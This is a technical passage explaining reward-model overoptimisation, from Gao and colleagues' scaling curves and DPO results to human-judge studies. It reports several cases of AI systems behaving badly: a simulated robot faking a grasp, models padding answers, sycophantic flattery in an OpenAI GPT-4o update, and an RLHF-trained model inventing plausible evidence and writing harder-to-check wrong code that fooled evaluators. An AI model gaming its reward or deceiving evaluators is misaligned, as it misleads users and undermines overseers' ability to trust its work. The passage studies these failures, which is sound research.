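To plot the curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of optimisation pressure, and they used the KL divergence from the starting policy. The formula given earlier for best-of-n depends only on the number of draws, for the following reason. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ answers falls below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the original probability of an answer at $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

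$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The scores themselves drop out, so a useless proxy moves the model exactly as far as a perfect one.

The derivation assumes that the model practically never gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the formula can overestimate the divergence when answers do repeat, using a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

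The error is tiny for long answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With a thousand draws and no answer more likely than one in a billion, this bound is 0.002. The formula could be inaccurate for prompts that call for a yes-or-no answer.

### The fitted curves

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit the gold score well:

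$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it bends down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written $\beta$.

The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ for reinforcement learning. Solving for $d$ in each case gives the first row of this table, and substituting that value back gives the second.

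| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

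For best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, values chosen for illustration, the peak is at $d = 1/0.6$, or about 1.67, which is a KL divergence of 2.78. Setting $\log n - (n-1)/n$ equal to 2.78 gives an $n$ of about 43.

| Answers drawn | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
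| 182,000 | 3.33 | 0 |

Ten draws give more than 90% of the possible gain. Going from 43 draws to a thousand loses about a fifth of that gain. At a $d$ of about 3.33, the selected answers are no better than random ones. A developer who has to guess where the peak is loses little by stopping early here.

For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72, and the gain is gone when $d$ reaches 7.39. This decline is more gradual than for best-of-n, which loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

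Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 draws well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, so it wasn't tested on new results. That formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. This is their interpretation of $\beta$, and they did not test it separately.

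### What changes the gap

Larger proxies did better. For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak for one size of proxy from results for the other sizes.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons produced the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The coefficients showed no clear pattern as the data grew.

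Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy was apparently no better at finding the proxy's mistakes. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models able to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

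Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner. At any given distance from the start, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. In these runs, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues say the finding could be sensitive to their training settings, and PPO already limits each update, so this is weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

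Distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, and further before doing the same damage. When the true score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked alike, except that reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak true score.

Developers often collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and every round begins again on the same curve, the total gold score is

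$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, four rounds over a total distance of 7.39 would score 5.1, while a single round over the same distance would score zero. The four-round score is nearly four times the most a single round could score at any distance. They did not run the experiment, and such a large gain is a reason to doubt the assumption, since a policy that has already improved probably has less left to gain.

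### What a gold model leaves out

When the true score is known, researchers can trace the whole curve, including the part where the policy gets worse, and measure the gap between the proxy score and the true score at each point. They can also repeat the experiment cheaply, changing one thing at a time. Researchers can rarely do either in experiments with people.

But the gold model's scores are correct only by definition. In the riddle above, it gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "a sponge", 0.48, so the experiment counts the pothole answer as an improvement.

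The gold model also lacks a human rater's particular weaknesses. It always gives the same answer the same score, unaffected by fatigue or a lack of time to check claims. It learned from human comparisons and may have absorbed some of the raters' tastes, but the design treats those tastes as correct. Gao and colleagues call the mismatch between labels and what people intend a second source of overoptimisation, and regard its absence from their setup as their main limitation. They also note that reward models may resemble one another. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and a mistake they share doesn't show up as a gap between their scores.

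Later experiments replace the gold model with something stronger. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades answers against lists of criteria. Its reference score counts a criterion as met only when GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one strong judge from a different model family and states that this judge is not ground truth. It adds that a fixed bias in the judge would shift the whole gold curve up or down, and could not make it fall while the proxy curve rises. That is correct for a fixed bias, but a judge that marks down a particular style could still produce a false decline if training makes that style more common.

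A task with checkable answers doesn't need a gold model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, against judge models and used a program to check the final answers. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, training against the judge did not detectably improve accuracy on new questions. Rewarding correct answers directly improved the larger policy, so its lack of improvement against the judges was due to their reward. The smaller policy didn't improve either way. Within a model family, the policies fooled the larger judge less, which agrees with the earlier finding about larger proxies. The true score was itself imperfect, since a check of individual answers found that the program had misgraded 5.7% of them.

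### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. They start from the ideal policy for training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and turn its formula round, which gives the reward that a policy implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can put the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to people's choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, penalise wrong predictions differently.

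In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation even in methods with no separate score to optimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using each method at seven penalty strengths. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

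As the penalty weakened and the models moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO barely declined. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the rise and fall remains unsettled.

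Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two conflicting judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the starting model gives those two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained model gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%, even though the data contain no evidence about the third answer's quality.

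They also checked whether the usual training statistics could serve as a warning. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implied reward predicted people's choices. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

This is not quite an experiment with a known true score, because people made the training comparisons and GPT-4 judged the final outputs. A falling win rate could therefore partly reflect differences between human preferences and GPT-4's. In the original design, the same gold model does both jobs.

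### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy within a KL divergence $K$ of the starting model, trained on $M$ comparisons, they prove that

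$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, holds however good the policy's information is, and it explains why the older curves initially rise with $\sqrt{K}$. For best-of-43, $K$ is 2.78, so the gain can be at most 2.36 standard deviations. Picking the truly best of 43 answers would gain about 2.2, so the gain follows a curve of this kind even when the score is perfect.

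The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this model they give no information about any other answer. The most the policy can do is choose the best of the about $2pM$ answers in the data that suit the prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws grows only as fast as $\sqrt{\log m}$, so data has steeply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by 9%.

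The advice for developers is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the theory is too loose to determine a stopping point. Aouad and colleagues prove that a gain of the same form is achievable, but with $\sqrt{M}$ in place of $M$ inside the logarithm. For 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget could be anywhere from 6.3 to 12.6 even if $p = 1$, and nobody knows $p$ for a real model. In best-of-n sampling, that range corresponds to about 1,500 to 800,000 draws.

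They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each one, they found the peak gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, then checked how this peak grew with the number of comparisons. The table shows the share of variation that each form explained for the smallest proxy.

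| Form of growth | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| $M$ | 57.1% | 53.7% |

Growth is clearly much slower than $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. The two are indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger proxies trained on exact labels.

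Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The proxies may have improved because the larger datasets contained more kinds of question, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of having more comparisons.

The new law also predicts only the height of the peak, not how steeply the gold score falls after it. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its average true value given all the comparisons. Expected gold and proxy scores are then equal, so the gain levels off under stronger optimization and never falls. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from real proxies being worse than this ideal. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training a policy, and used no human preferences.

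### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also raise a score by rewriting a model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares this with training the model's weights and selecting among its outputs. Its main example is a calculation with two faulty scores and five possible outputs whose true values are fixed in advance.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
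|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare outputs and score B overrates the commonest one. The average true value at the start is 0.31.

Under score A, selection at first raises the average true value, which reaches 0.68 with eight draws because the winner is usually output c. With a hundred draws the average falls to 0.29, below its starting value, as d and e replace c as the usual winners. Under score B the average falls immediately, to 0.18 with two draws.

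The calculation represents training by reweighting all five outputs freely, as the ideal solution with a KL penalty would. It represents prompts by allowing movement along one fixed direction, up to a limit. The next table gives average true values. "Strongest" means the most optimisation tested for each method.

| Method | Score A, best point | Score A, strongest | Score B, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
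| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompts | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompts look safe under score A only because the limit stops them before output e dominates. Under score B, the same limit does not prevent the bad output, which is close enough to be reached before the limit applies. The rows also do not rank the methods, because each method stops at a different point, and real prompts may not behave like the invented family.

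The example shows why the distance a model moves doesn't reliably indicate the damage. Under score A, selection reaches its best result at a KL divergence of about 1.1. Under score B, putting all the probability on the worthless output a takes a divergence of only 0.69. A KL limit can still cap the added error. If the scoring errors all lie within a range of width $w$, a policy at divergence $K$ can increase the average overestimate by at most $w\sqrt{K/2}$. For score B that cap is 0.56, and the actual increase is 0.46.

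Limiting the length of a prompt or the number of edits provides no such cap, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a production system in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that a judge model favoured. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Anyone could read the new prompt, but showing that the work had not improved required a separate measure of the defects.

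## Experiments with human judges

Gao and colleagues' gold model left out the weaknesses of human raters. A policy trained on people's approval can gain more approval by giving better answers or by giving answers whose faults people are likely to miss. Approval rises either way, so researchers who use human judges need a second measure, such as the score in a game, the answer key to a reading test or the opinion of more careful judges.

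### Robots judged from short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips. Each choice took them three to five seconds on average.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot whose task was to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators probably judged the clips sensibly, given that they saw the scene from one camera. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The post gives no indication of how often such tricks arose, so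 the case shows only that they can occur.

In most of the other tasks, the researchers had a true score but hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the true score. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of error-free comparisons generated from the game's score. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than training on the score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

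A failure in Pong had a different cause. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had no examples of the situations that the agent reached later. Better raters would have helped with the grasping robot, but the comparisons in this test came from the game's true score, so they contained no mistakes to correct.

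### Summaries optimised too far

Summaries have no built-in score, so Stiennon and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with fresh human judgements. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but the labellers' ratings fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold model as the standard instead of real people. The labellers weren't fooled, but the reward model had failed to imitate their judgments accurately.

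The experiment can't show whether labellers were right about the summaries they liked. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers preferred summaries that copied heavily from the source, but the researchers thought those summaries were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely and kept checking their choices. These labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Reddit posts are also short enough for a labeller to read in full, which makes a false statement in a summary fairly easy to catch.

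In the same study, ROUGE became less reliable once the model was trained with human feedback. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on those summaries.

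### Longer answers

Models trained with human feedback tend to write more, and people may prefer longer answers whether or not they are better. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over imitation for the larger model. After they controlled for length, people still preferred the summaries from the larger model trained with human feedback to the original ones about 65% of the time. But the reward model was more biased toward length than people were. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

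Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range. If short answers always scored 1 and long ones always scored 3, reducing the share of short answers from 80% to 20% would raise the average score from 1.4 to 2.6, even though scores at each length stayed the same.

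They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. They also trained a policy on length alone, with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly the target length $L$. A third method took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

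| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for all but 2% of the gain in reward. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15%.

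The win rates come from simulated judges built on OpenAI's models, so they don't measure what people would prefer. These judges may favour length, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training on length must therefore have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the policy could only write longer answers by describing more. If so, some of the extra length was useful, and a reward gain "due to length" isn't always reward hacking.

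Length also seems to have been an easy shortcut for the reward models, but not the only way to predict the judges' choices. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. But another change they made halved the correlation between score and length, with accuracy at 62.5%.

### Agreeable answers

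Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it consistently in several AI assistants trained partly on human feedback. To find out whether the feedback was responsible, they used 23 features to describe each pair of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same.

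Raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, but they also favoured truthful answers. Whether they favour a false answer that agrees with the user therefore depends on which preference is stronger for that question.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on hh-rlhf and two other datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common. The difference varied between datasets and was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data creates pressure to agree in some places but doesn't teach flattery everywhere. It also cites two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found that preferred answers were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in all four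 datasets. The other found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal relationships.

A small preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when everything else is equal. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward lead of 0.2 points. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. Two answers that were equally likely before training would then have probabilities of 88% and 12%. Training magnifies a small preference for truth in the same way, so the size of either preference alone doesn't predict how the model will behave.

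### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human preferences makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. Analyses of preference data show what raters reward, but not whether training has this effect. Some earlier experiments had instructed a model to deceive people, but Wen and colleagues studied what RLHF produced without such an instruction. Lang and colleagues, whose theory covers raters who see only part of a model's work, call this study the closest to their own.

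The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers and argued for it. People who had read without a time limit determined the correct answer. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on earlier human judgements of such arguments, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

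In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems that came with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study usually tried two or three simple tests. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

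Evaluators judged 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

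Real accuracy barely changed. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

These figures also reveal where the extra approval went. Approval plus accuracy counts every correct answer that evaluators accepted twice, and every mistaken verdict once. Subtracting the error rate and halving the result therefore gives the share of answers that were both correct and accepted. With the general reward, that share changed by

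$$\frac{9.4 - 1.8 - 7.4}{2} = 0.1 \text{ points.}$$

The other 9.3 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and, assuming accuracy stayed level, about 5 points fewer correct ones.

Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

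The model's wrong answers were harder to catch after training. On the reading task, it invented more plausible evidence and no longer argued for one option halfway through and the other at the end. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For one problem, the original model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the full tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, yet it passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

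When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests the damage came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that another team had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. The incentive doesn't require deliberate dishonesty, so the model may have had no internal state resembling it. Or the method may not have worked on this model for some other reason.

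### A dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that important text was missing during training. On the reading task, the policy received only about the first tenth of the passage, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 89% of these extracts as insufficient to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Neither the policy nor the reward models could distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so training could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

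The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, giving the full passage to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and marked which quotations came from the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at around 50%.

The new run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also ran their improved set-up without the text that was missing from the original training runs. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the score rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text entirely explains the hacking in the original runs. The choice of model or the new prompts must have mattered as well. Under a looser definition, a rising score with flat accuracy would also count as reward hacking.

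The tests were not repeated with human evaluators, and nobody measured whether people would accept the errors of a model with 72% accuracy more readily than the original model's.

Wen and colleagues reply in the online version of the critique that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They withheld the passage to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time they have. They say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. They accept that where unintended deception begins is open to debate.

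The reply is right that people with three minutes can't check everything. But a person with the passage can look up a suspicious quotation, and the reward model could not. The original paper also presents its method as standard RLHF and doesn't discuss the missing text. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but also from the policy's, so a reader couldn't have worked out what happened.

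The reading result is therefore good evidence of what happens when the reward can't check the facts, but weak evidence about RLHF in general. The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment was designed to resemble human testing, not learned from human judgements.

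### Raters' time, skill and pay

A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, so an evaluator would have to read at about five times normal speed to finish it in three minutes, with no time left to think about the argument. Even with the original model, evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing.

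Wen and colleagues began with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who agreed with the model blindly, cheated or wrote sloppy tests, so the remaining judges were not careless. Ordinary users might do worse, while experts with a few hours would surely do better. Each task had one time limit and one kind of evaluator, so the experiment can't show how quickly the effect would shrink with more time or skill.

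The readers had little financial reason to try hard. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so tossing a coin would earn them $2.25 on average. With their accuracy on the original model, they earned about $2.36, or 11 cents more for three minutes of reading.

The programmers' pay also makes their stated confidence hard to interpret. They earned $9 if they were certain and right, and $1 if they were certain and wrong. An answer given with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

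Better judgements cost more. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling for their work on summaries. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a summary of that work, they hired a few contractors on flat pay instead of using crowd workers. Flat pay removes the incentive to rush that payment per comparison creates, much as a flat fee removes a tax preparer's direct reward for a larger refund.

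### When only a few users can be misled

Developers can also train on feedback from a product's own users, as OpenAI did for its 2025 update to GPT-4o. Chandna and colleagues consider this different in an important way from training on paid annotators' judgements, and accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. Users aren't paid to look for mistakes, and some are much easier to mislead than others. Williams and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by training models on feedback from simulated users, only a small share of whom could be misled.

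A hypothetical example shows why a small share of users might be enough. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point from every user, while false reassurance earns 2 points from the 1% of users who believe it and nothing from the rest. A model that treats everyone alike scores higher by being honest, because false reassurance averages only 0.02 points. A model that can recognise the 1% from what they write can average 1.01 points by falsely reassuring them and being honest with everyone else.

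The gain in the average is tiny, but the ideal policy under a KL penalty treats each prompt separately. If the penalty is weak, a one-point lead is enough for false reassurance to replace honesty almost entirely in conversations with the users who fall for it, however few they are. Real training is less precise. The model learns from sampled conversations, so it would be slower to pick up a habit that is rewarded only with rare users, and would do so only if their messages distinguished them from other users.

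Simulated users make such a habit easy to measure, because the researchers decide in advance who can be misled. But simulated users may not respond as real people would, and a developer studying real users would first have to find the affected conversations. If 1% of conversations contain false reassurance, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none.

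## Observations of deployed systems

A company that trains a model on feedback from real users does not know in advance which users the model could mislead, so it may discover a problem only after release. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI later published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by testing many small changes separately and combining the promising ones in a new model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the developers decide how much each signal counts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher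 data.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the other signals average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If the main signal has a weight of $w$ and the others share the rest, the honest answer leads by

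$$0.4w - 0.3(1-w) = 0.7w - 0.3$$

With $w = 0.7$, the honest answer is ahead by 0.19. Suppose the developers are considering three changes that would each lower $w$ by 0.1. Any one alone leaves the honest answer 0.12 ahead, so each change passes when tested separately. All three together put the flattering answer 0.02 ahead, and training starts to favour it.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

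The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward signal because it measured nearly the same thing. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a count of thumbs-ups, even if its answers haven't improved. The expert testers provided a more independent, though vague, measure.

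The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

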